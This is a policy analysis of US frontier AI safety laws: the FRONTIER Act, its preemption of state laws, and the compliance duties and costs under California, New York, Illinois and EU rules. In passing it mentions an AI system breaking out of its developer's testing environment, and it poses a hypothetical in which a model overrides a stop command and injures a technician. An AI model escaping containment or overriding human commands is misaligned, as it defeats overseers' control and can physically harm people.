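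State legislators would therefore have had little reason to update their development rules in the meantime. In 2030, rules last revised in 2026 could have applied to developers of models several generations newer. Critics who say the draft would freeze state protections are partly right, even though the ban is temporary.

Each part has its own expiry clause, and the draft does not require Congress to renew them together. A later Congress could extend the preemption and let the developers' duties lapse, which would amount to the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025. But that would take a new law, and if Congress did nothing, the states would get their powers back.

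### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, the same six representatives who backed the June draft introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as legislative text for one part of that draft. The Hugging Face attack had just become public. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, one sponsor cited a system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire".

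The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stricter than the June draft in several ways. It would give developers 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York and Illinois, and require them to send summaries of internal-use risk every three months. It would also let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks, a power no state law gives officials, so a developer could no longer comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

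The bill selects developers mainly by what they spend. It defines a "large" developer as one that, over three years, spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million. This would cover start-ups that New York's revenue test leaves out because they raise billions from investors before earning much. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their framework, under rules that closely match Illinois's. Only "very large" developers, which spent at least $10 billion on AI and had more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

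A new under secretary of commerce could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Officials could exempt a company that turned out to be harmless, but they could not bring in one that found a cheaper way to train a dangerous model. The under secretary's power to write rules is also hard to reconcile with the White House's advice against creating a new rulemaking body.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. This power goes further than SB 1047, which would only have required developers to be able to halt their own models.

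### A ceiling with no expiry date

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. This ban would have no expiry date, unlike the preemption in the June draft.

The word "new" makes the scope of section 9 unclear. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the section is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But a court would start with the text, and California could argue that a duty developers have had since January 2026 isn't new. "New" could also mean that a duty adds something to the federal rules, in which case a state could keep the duties that match them. The ban on "enforcing" such obligations suggests that the sponsors meant to displace existing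 laws too, and deleting "new" would make that clear.

The table assumes that the sponsors' reading is right.

| State duty | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Mostly preempted before release | Preempted |
| Publish transparency reports | Unclear | Preempted |
| Report incidents | Preempted before release, probably not after | Preempted |
| Summarise internal-use risk | Unclear | Preempted |
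| Undergo audits (Illinois) | Preempted for work before release | Preempted |
| Register (New York and Illinois) | Partly preempted | Probably preempted |
| Protect frontier whistleblowers (California and Illinois) | Unclear | Probably not preempted |
| **How long preemption lasts** | **Three years** | **No limit** |

The FRONTIER Act's list is clearer than the June draft's line between development and deployment, and it leaves more of the rest of AI law in place. The Act also preserves state laws that protect children, state rules for governments' own use of AI, and generally applicable laws.

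But the list, which covers disclosure, auditing and reporting, doesn't mention a ban on releasing dangerous models or a duty to be able to shut them down. Read literally, section 9 would stop California from requiring a safety document on a website, but not from re-enacting the strictest parts of SB 1047. It might also allow the monitoring duty that OpenAI requested in August. The sponsors presumably didn't intend to preempt the milder laws that states passed while allowing the stricter ones they rejected, and a court could still find that the stricter laws conflict with the federal scheme.

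A federal floor would also cause only limited duplication, because the state laws already allow for one. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without section 9, its incident rules would probably satisfy the deference provisions in California and New York, though Illinois might object that the federal audits don't cover incident reporting. Developers could still use the same framework everywhere and reuse much of the same audit. They would have to register with New York and Illinois as well as the federal government, a minor burden that would hardly threaten American AI.

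A ceiling mainly adds protection against future state laws. This has some value to developers, since Illinois added audits within months of New York's decision to match California. But along with a few redundant filings, the states would lose the power to respond if the federal rules proved too weak or the Commerce Department failed to enforce them.

### The dispute over the exchange

Supporters of the June draft repeated the patchwork argument. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the United States to fall behind China (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Only three state legislatures had passed frontier laws by then, largely from one template. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* puts the argument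 more carefully, saying that proponents expect a single federal baseline for frontier development to support innovation and reduce fragmentation.

Obernolte and Trahan made a different argument in an op-ed that DLA Piper quotes: "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." This is a good reason for Congress to act, but it supports a federal minimum at least as well as a law that bars states from requiring more. A minimum would protect people in every state, and ending Illinois's audits would not make anyone in Ohio safer.

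The supporters' case is stronger on national security. The June draft would have CAISI work with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies, and would authorise $100 million a year for it. But federal expertise justifies a ceiling only if state rules interfere with federal ones, for instance by requiring developers to disclose information that federal officials want kept secret. New York's lack of an exemption for federal contracts is a real example of this, but Congress could fix it with a much narrower clause.

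Democrats on the House's AI commission opposed the June draft within hours, DLA Piper reports. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the idea of preemption, and that one safety group complained the draft did too little about advanced AI. By mid-June, opponents included industry, labour and civil society groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

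The complaint about advanced AI needs some qualification, because on paper the draft goes further than any state law: it requires an outside party to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. But it sets no fine for inadequate safeguards themselves, and most of the duties would end within three years. A critic who expects much more powerful systems by 2030 could reasonably find that too little.

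Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had analysed the moratorium, argues that SB 53 would be inadequate as a national standard. That view is compatible with supporting SB 53 as a state law, because other states can fill gaps in California's rules, as Illinois did with audits. Under a federal ceiling, gaps would remain until Congress acted again, so federal rules need to be better the more state law they displace.

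Others want the states to keep experimenting in parallel, and the two federal texts are some of the best evidence for their view. The frameworks come from California, the ownership disclosures from New York, and the yearly compliance audit from Illinois. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would have had far less to copy. But a successful experiment is also a reason to adopt the result nationally, and companies can fairly ask at some point for the experimenting to end.

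The libertarian Cato Institute objects to federal rules that leave state laws standing. It is right that a federal minimum standard would not reduce the number of rulebooks. It would add another unless there were provisions for states to accept compliance with the federal law in place of compliance with their own. Cato's objection is a reason to reject a federal law without such provisions, but a weaker reason to reject one with them.

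The White House was another obstacle. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. Both texts offer preemption in exchange for duties on companies, and people who want only one of the two can easily upset that compromise.

### Prospects after the midterms

Neither text has become law. The June draft was a request for comments, and its frontier provisions became the starting point for the FRONTIER Act. The House referred that bill to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers that month.

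Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. With so little time left, the most likely way to pass preemption this year would be to attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass, as Republican leaders tried to do with the defence bill in 2025. That route favours preemption over the duties that are supposed to accompany it, because a ban on state laws fits in a paragraph, while the FRONTIER Act takes more than 70 pages to set up audits, reports and emergency orders.

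Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, Klaassen and Klonick, 2026) predicts that the result won't end the patchwork but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. That seems plausible, because Democrats will choose which bills reach a vote, and Maria Cantwell, who helped defeat the moratorium, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. A ban on state laws that puts nothing in their place now looks very unlikely to pass.

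A federal floor, which would let states pass stricter laws, is still far from certain. Democrats will need some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and then the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to override state AI laws. Trump could refuse any such floor, and Democrats could reject any bill that stops states from going further, which would leave the existing state laws in force. This gives Democrats a better fallback than they had in 2024, when rejecting a federal bill would have left no frontier law anywhere in the country.

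The disagreement does not follow party lines neatly. On 2 December a panel on preemption brought together Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, Matt Schruers from the technology industry, and Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes them as offering competing views. EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025. Its main legal argument is that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). That argument is strong against Trump's executive order, but it does not apply to Congress, which could preempt all three frontier laws.

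Preemption will be harder to argue for after 1 January, when New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect, two days before the new Congress begins. Until now, federal legislators have mostly debated whether to block state duties before developers had to meet them. From January, a federal ceiling would remove duties that the largest developers are already meeting in three states.

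## What the state laws demand of one large developer, compared

From 1 January 2027, the largest frontier developers will have duties under three state laws. The law firm Skadden tells clients that Illinois has added to an "emerging patchwork", while another firm, DLA Piper, sees the same three laws as an emerging national standard. One way to settle the disagreement is to work out what a single large developer must do for each state, what it can do once for all three, and how much the differences cost it.

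### Which companies the laws cover

No state has yet named the companies its law covers. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that neither New York's law nor the announcement of its registration portal names any. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the developers that register, and the first official list should come in 2027.

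Until then, estimates vary widely. CSIS counted three models, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and concluded that in practice the laws would reach only xAI and OpenAI. It relied on Epoch AI, a research group that uses what developers make public to estimate how much computing power they used.

The count is probably too low. The estimates run to May 2026, but all three models came out between February and July 2025. CSIS describes a newer model, Anthropic's Mythos, which reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, but Mythos is not among the three. The legal definition in the Illinois General Assembly's text, which follows the California template, also counts the computing a developer used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) after the original training run.

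Companies' actions are better evidence of whether SB 53 applies to them. Anthropic has no model on Epoch's list, but it has published a framework to comply with the law. It probably wouldn't volunteer to be covered by a law that carries fines if it thought the law didn't apply.

Brookings, another Washington think tank, estimated that California's law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also claimed that no current model reaches the computing threshold. That contradicts Epoch's estimates and seems inconsistent with Brookings' own count, since a company that has never trained a frontier model isn't a frontier developer. The count still looks about right, because adding xAI to Brookings' five examples makes six.

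METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, listed twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in its December 2025 report, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve is a rough upper limit, at least outside China, on the number of companies that meet both the revenue and computing thresholds. Several of the twelve, such as Cohere and Magic, are much smaller than the others and may miss one or both.

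Europe covers more models because its threshold is a tenth of the states'. CSIS counted about fifteen models between the two thresholds. The website EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models subject to the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice. So any company large enough to fall under the state laws that also sells its frontier models in Europe already has duties under European law.

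The state laws differ slightly in scope, but not in ways that matter to a company that sells its models nationwide. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California and Illinois set no such territorial test.

### The rules side by side

The table compares the main duties of a large frontier developer. The last column classifies the overlap among the three states, and also the overlap with Europe where that differs.

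| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice | Kind of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Over 10^25 operations by default, no revenue test | Duplication among states, divergence with Europe |
| Framework | Published, ten topics | Same topics, "in detail" | Same topics, from 2028 | Framework for the regulator, with a public summary | Duplication among states, divergence with Europe |
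| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Divergence |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline | Duplication among states |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Outside testing of models, with exceptions | Divergence |
| Whistleblowers | Special protections | No special rules | Special protections | General EU whistleblowing law | Divergence |
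| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services, attorney general | Emergency management agency, attorney general | European AI Office | Duplication of filings |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Divergence in the penalty only |

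The requirements in the table don't conflict. Where they differ by a number, a developer can follow the stricter one. CSIS reports that most of the frameworks it compared make developers keep compliance documents for the life of a model plus five years, while the EU requires ten years, so a developer can satisfy both by keeping everything for whichever period is longer.

The closest things to a conflict, which are not in the table, are federal contracts that forbid a report New York or Illinois requires, and California's future record-keeping rules for auditors. Neither forces a developer to break one state's law to obey another's.

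The widest gap is between Europe and the states. The Code covers harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which no state frontier law mentions. Under Illinois law, an outside auditor checks whether the company did what it promised, while under the Code an outside evaluator tests the model itself. The Code excuses a developer from outside testing if its model resembles one already considered safe enough, or if the developer can't find qualified experts. Neither check replaces the other, though the Illinois auditor could use the European evaluator's report as evidence that the company did the testing it had promised.

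European fines are also far larger. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, or 200 times the highest state penalty for a single violation.

Even if Congress preempted every state frontier law, EU law would still require a developer that sells in Europe to assess its models, write a framework and watch for serious incidents.

### One accident and four deadlines

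The laws differ most on incident reporting. Suppose a developer sells a frontier model across the United States and Europe, and also uses it to control a robotic arm in its laboratory. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the arm fails to stop on command and crushes a technician's hand. Staff cut the power, so nobody is in further danger and the states' 24-hour rules don't apply. At first they suspect a faulty motor. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, staff learn from the logs that the model had overridden the command.

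All three states would treat this accident as a loss of control that causes bodily injury. The Code should treat it as serious harm to a person's health, assuming the Code covers accidents outside Europe.

| | Deadline | What starts the clock | Last moment to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred or, if earlier, learning enough to reasonably believe it did | Saturday 6 March, 9 a.m. |
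| Illinois | 72 hours | Learning enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred | Saturday 6 March, 9 a.m. |
| California | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Thursday 18 March |
| EU Code | 15 days | Becoming aware that the model was involved | Thursday 18 March |

A report on Friday would meet every deadline in the table. New York or Illinois could argue, however, that staff knew enough on Monday, when the arm ignored the command, and 72 hours from then is 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. A cautious lawyer would want to file before that, so that the report is on time in every state however officials read the facts.

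The same incident report could serve all three states. Illinois asks only for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and lets the developer amend the report as it learns more. Its reporting form will also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer would have to send the report to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's new office, and both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. Europe would require a fuller account, and a final report once the developer had resolved the incident.

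Filing in several states shouldn't make the accident much more public either. Illinois exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law, and Bot Mutiny reports that New York does the same.

The example is an easy case because someone was hurt. The states might not require a developer to report an intrusion like the Hugging Face attack, while the Code requires a report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The Code allows only two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a developer that applied New York's 72-hour deadline everywhere would sometimes report late in Europe.

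The company could still cover all four regimes with a single internal procedure. It would report within 48 hours, or within 24 if lives are at imminent risk, and its list of reportable events would include both the American and the European ones. This procedure would be more demanding than any single law.

### Why the cost does not multiply by the number of states

A developer's total cost of complying with several states' laws is roughly the cost of meeting each distinct duty once, in its strictest form, plus the cost of whatever each state requires separately, such as filings and fees. Most of the work needs doing only once. Multiplying the cost of one state's law by the number of states would be right only if the developer had to start from scratch in each state.

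The figures below are invented and only show how the sums work. In this example, meeting the shared duties costs $3 million a year, an Illinois audit $1 million, filing and local legal advice $100,000 per state, and the regulator's fee $1 million in each state that charges one.

| Illustrative yearly cost, in $ million | Repeating all the work in each state | Doing the shared work once |
|---|---:|---:|
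| Framework, transparency reports, incident monitoring | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Illinois audit | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Filing and legal advice in three states | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fees in New York and Illinois | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **12.3** | **6.3** |

If a fourth state copied New York's law, the developer's costs would rise by $1.1 million, although complying with that state's law would cost $4.1 million if it were the only one.

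If Congress replaced the three state laws with one national law that had the same duties, one filing and one fee, the developer in this example would still pay $5.1 million for the duties themselves. It would save $1.2 million, the added cost of having three governments instead of one, which is 0.24% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million.

Unlike the other requirements, the fees multiply as more states pass laws. New York and Illinois both divide the cost of running their programmes among the few developers they cover, and Illinois also requires those developers to make up any deficit from earlier years. If twenty states each set up an office and charged the same six companies for it, the fees could easily exceed the cost of the safety work. A national regulator has a clear advantage here, though states could also avoid the problem by charging no fees, as California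 does.

The calculation also depends on states copying one another. When a state creates a new duty, as Illinois did with audits, the combined total rises by the full cost of complying with that duty.

### What developers have published

OpenAI uses one public document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* of 28 May 2026, for both California's law and the EU Code. According to the document, it is the company's frontier AI framework under California's law and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025.

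OpenAI merged the two sets of rules mostly by taking the broader version of each requirement. Its framework uses the European term "systemic risk" for California's catastrophic risks as well. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, which both regimes address, and harmful manipulation, which California's law does not address. One model report serves as both the European "Safety and Security Model Report" and California's transparency report. OpenAI reviews the whole framework at least every 12 months and publishes material changes within California's 30-day deadline.

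A few parts remain separate. An American company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in Europe. For models covered by the EU rules, OpenAI also considers every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating.

The document gives more detail about incidents, for which OpenAI keeps one response plan with broad definitions suited to quick decisions. Staff investigate first, and the company then checks which laws require a report and by when. This approach is similar to the one in the robotic arm example, and it means another state's law adds a legal check at the end instead of a second investigation.

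Although California had not granted Lehane's request to treat signing the European code as compliance, OpenAI met both sets of requirements with a document of about 20 pages. The document's length doesn't show how much work it took, but OpenAI would have had to do most of that work for Europe anyway.

OpenAI describes the document as meeting the requirements of "various frontier AI laws" but names no state except California. Hochul had signed New York's final text two months earlier, and Illinois's bill had only just passed. Both states require the same ten topics as California, so OpenAI could probably use the document there with modest changes. New York may require more detail than California does, for instance in the section on outside experts, which mostly says that OpenAI "may" consult them.

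Anthropic took a similar approach in December 2025. It wrote that its Frontier Compliance Framework would serve for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", without naming the others. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage or loss of control by AI. Anthropic had also said it intended to sign the European code, which includes harmful manipulation, so it would need to add that risk to the framework or deal with it elsewhere.

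Both companies also keep a separate voluntary policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) describes its voluntary policy as the foundation and the new document as applying the relevant parts to specific legal duties. Differences between states don't explain this apparent duplication. A developer that breaks its published framework breaks the law, so it has a reason to keep more ambitious or experimental promises in a document that no state can enforce. A single federal law with the same rule would give it the same reason.

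The evidence on Google, Meta and xAI is older. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared developers' frameworks with the European code. For these three companies it used one document each, published in September 2025 by Google DeepMind, August by xAI and July by Meta. All three predate Newsom's signing of SB 53, so they show that the companies had frameworks to build on, but not how the companies have since handled several laws.

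Researchers at Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative also compared company frameworks with the European code in 2025 and, according to CSIS, found a great deal of alignment. This supports Anthropic's claim that SB 53 mostly formalised what leading developers already did. But a company can have a policy without carrying it out. CSIS also cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Following a serious framework could cost the other four much more, though again because of the duty itself rather than the number of states imposing it.

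### What the cost estimates measure

No one seems to have published an estimate of what the three frontier laws cost developers. The figures cited in the debate measure other things.

Legislatures' fiscal analyses of bills estimate the cost to the government, not to developers. For example, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection marked SB 53 "Fiscal: Yes" in its September 2025 analysis, which indicates only an effect on the state's budget. In New York and Illinois, an estimate of the government's costs would be more useful because developers have to pay the regulator's costs, but it would still leave out what they spend on their own compliance.

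The largest figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), published while Congress was considering preemption in the defence bill, CCIA claimed that overriding state AI rules would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035.

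This is an estimate of benefits to the federal budget, and it covers state AI rules in general. According to S&P Global (2025), the savings come from cheaper government purchases and extra tax revenue, on the theory that AI would spread faster and make the economy more productive. CFO Dive reports that one component is $39 billion. If that is the saving on purchases, as it probably is, about $561 billion depends on the forecast of faster growth.

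That forecast is very sensitive to its assumptions. In another estimate, CCIA put the benefit at up to $269 billion over a decade, with $65 billion from procurement and up to $204 billion from tax revenue. The tax component of the $600 billion forecast is almost three times as large, though its procurement component is apparently smaller. CCIA's two estimates differ so much that they are weak evidence of the effect's true size.

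CCIA's explanation for slower adoption also fits frontier laws poorly. It rests partly on the risk of private lawsuits. CCIA argued that if one state let individuals sue, insurers might refuse to cover a whole category of AI tools and businesses across the country might stop using them. Under the three frontier laws, only state officials can seek penalties, and none of the laws puts duties on a business that only uses a frontier model. Heavy rules for developers could slow adoption indirectly by delaying new models, but CCIA's figure would then need an estimate of that delay, and publishing a framework is unlikely to delay a model much.

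The US Chamber of Commerce relies partly on a survey. Crenshaw reports that 65% of small businesses are concerned about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws, and that about a third may scale back their use of AI. These concerns may be a good reason for Congress to look at rules on hiring software or automated decisions. But the survey measures concern rather than spending, and very few small businesses train frontier models.

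CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (October 2025) warned that companies could face "a medley of compliance burdens". It compared SB 53 with the RAISE Act as New York's legislature had passed it, and listed five main differences: New York's required safeguards, the definition of a catastrophe, the reporting deadline, the penalties, and a public computing cluster that California planned for researchers.

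Hochul's amendments removed the first two differences and narrowed the gap in penalties. The computing cluster puts no duty on developers, so the reporting deadline is the only difference in duties left from CCIA's list. New York also added registration and fees, which CCIA could not have known about, but most of the differences CCIA warned about lasted less than six months.

### What remains of the worry

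The strongest remaining concerns are about how the laws could change. New York's regulators can write further reporting and publication rules without a new vote in the legislature. To show how broadly an agency can use such a power, Crenshaw cites California's privacy agency, which turned one line of the state's privacy law into ten pages of rules on algorithms, with a projected cost of over half a billion dollars. That cost would fall on a very large number of businesses, and New York's office has not yet proposed any rules. But the example shows that similar statutes can produce quite different obligations once agencies interpret them.

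Attorneys general could also interpret the same wording differently. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that New York's Department of Financial Services and its attorney general can both enforce parts of the act, so a developer has at least four enforcers to consider across three states.

A bank with billions in revenue might download an open frontier model and fine-tune it for its own use. Illinois defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model with computing power above the threshold, which suggests that the bank is not one, because its own share of the computing is small. But the definition of a frontier model counts the computing used in the original training run as well as in any later fine-tuning. An attorney general could therefore argue that the bank has trained a frontier model and is subject to the full set of duties. If a state took that view, its law would cover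 many more companies.

The argument for the bank seems better, and there is no sign that any state has taken the other view. A federal law with the same wording would be just as ambiguous, but it would have the real advantage that courts could eventually settle its meaning for the whole country. A ruling on Illinois's statute would not bind New York. States could reduce the problem by issuing joint guidance, perhaps with help from the report-sharing platform Narayan proposes.

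More audit laws would raise costs faster than more disclosure laws. One framework can satisfy many states' disclosure laws, but each state could require its own auditor, standards and report. With the invented figures above, if five states refused to accept one another's audits, the developer would pay $4 million a year more than for a single audit, which exceeds the cost of all the shared duties combined. So far only Illinois requires an audit, though Michigan's bill would too. CSIS reports that the Massachusetts bill leaves outside auditing optional. States that add audits could copy California's instruction to accept similar audits where practicable.

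Companies that newly cross the thresholds deserve more sympathy than the largest developers. The computing threshold is fixed while models keep getting larger, so some developers of the fifteen or so models just below it will probably cross it soon. A company that then passes $500 million in revenue would face three sets of rules without the staff that OpenAI and Anthropic have built up over years.

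Legislators have softened this transition. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million mainly has to file transparency and incident reports, which give it some practice before the full duties begin. Illinois gives a company at least 90 days to hire an auditor after it first qualifies as large. A newcomer can also study its competitors' published frameworks. With the invented figures, full compliance would cost a company just over the threshold about 1.3% of its revenue, which is noticeable but would rarely change whether it builds a model.

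The concern about safety staff is harder to resolve with money, because even a rich company can't quickly train more experts. Few people know how to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and explaining a test to a regulator takes time they could spend on the next one. Illinois adds to the demand by requiring auditors to have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. State agencies want similar people, as OpenAI's Kwon warned in 2024. Several governments and audit firms could compete with the developers for the same few hundred experts.

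Nobody appears to have measured how much expert time the state laws take up. Under OpenAI's framework, the legal department oversees updates and decides which ones the law requires, which suggests that lawyers do a good part of the extra work. The first report of an incident needs only a few facts. But a lawyer can't decide whether a model deceived its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk, and the experts who can will be busiest in the days after an incident, when New York and Illinois require reports. Developers could help settle this by publishing how many hours their safety teams spend on each law, but none seems to have done so.
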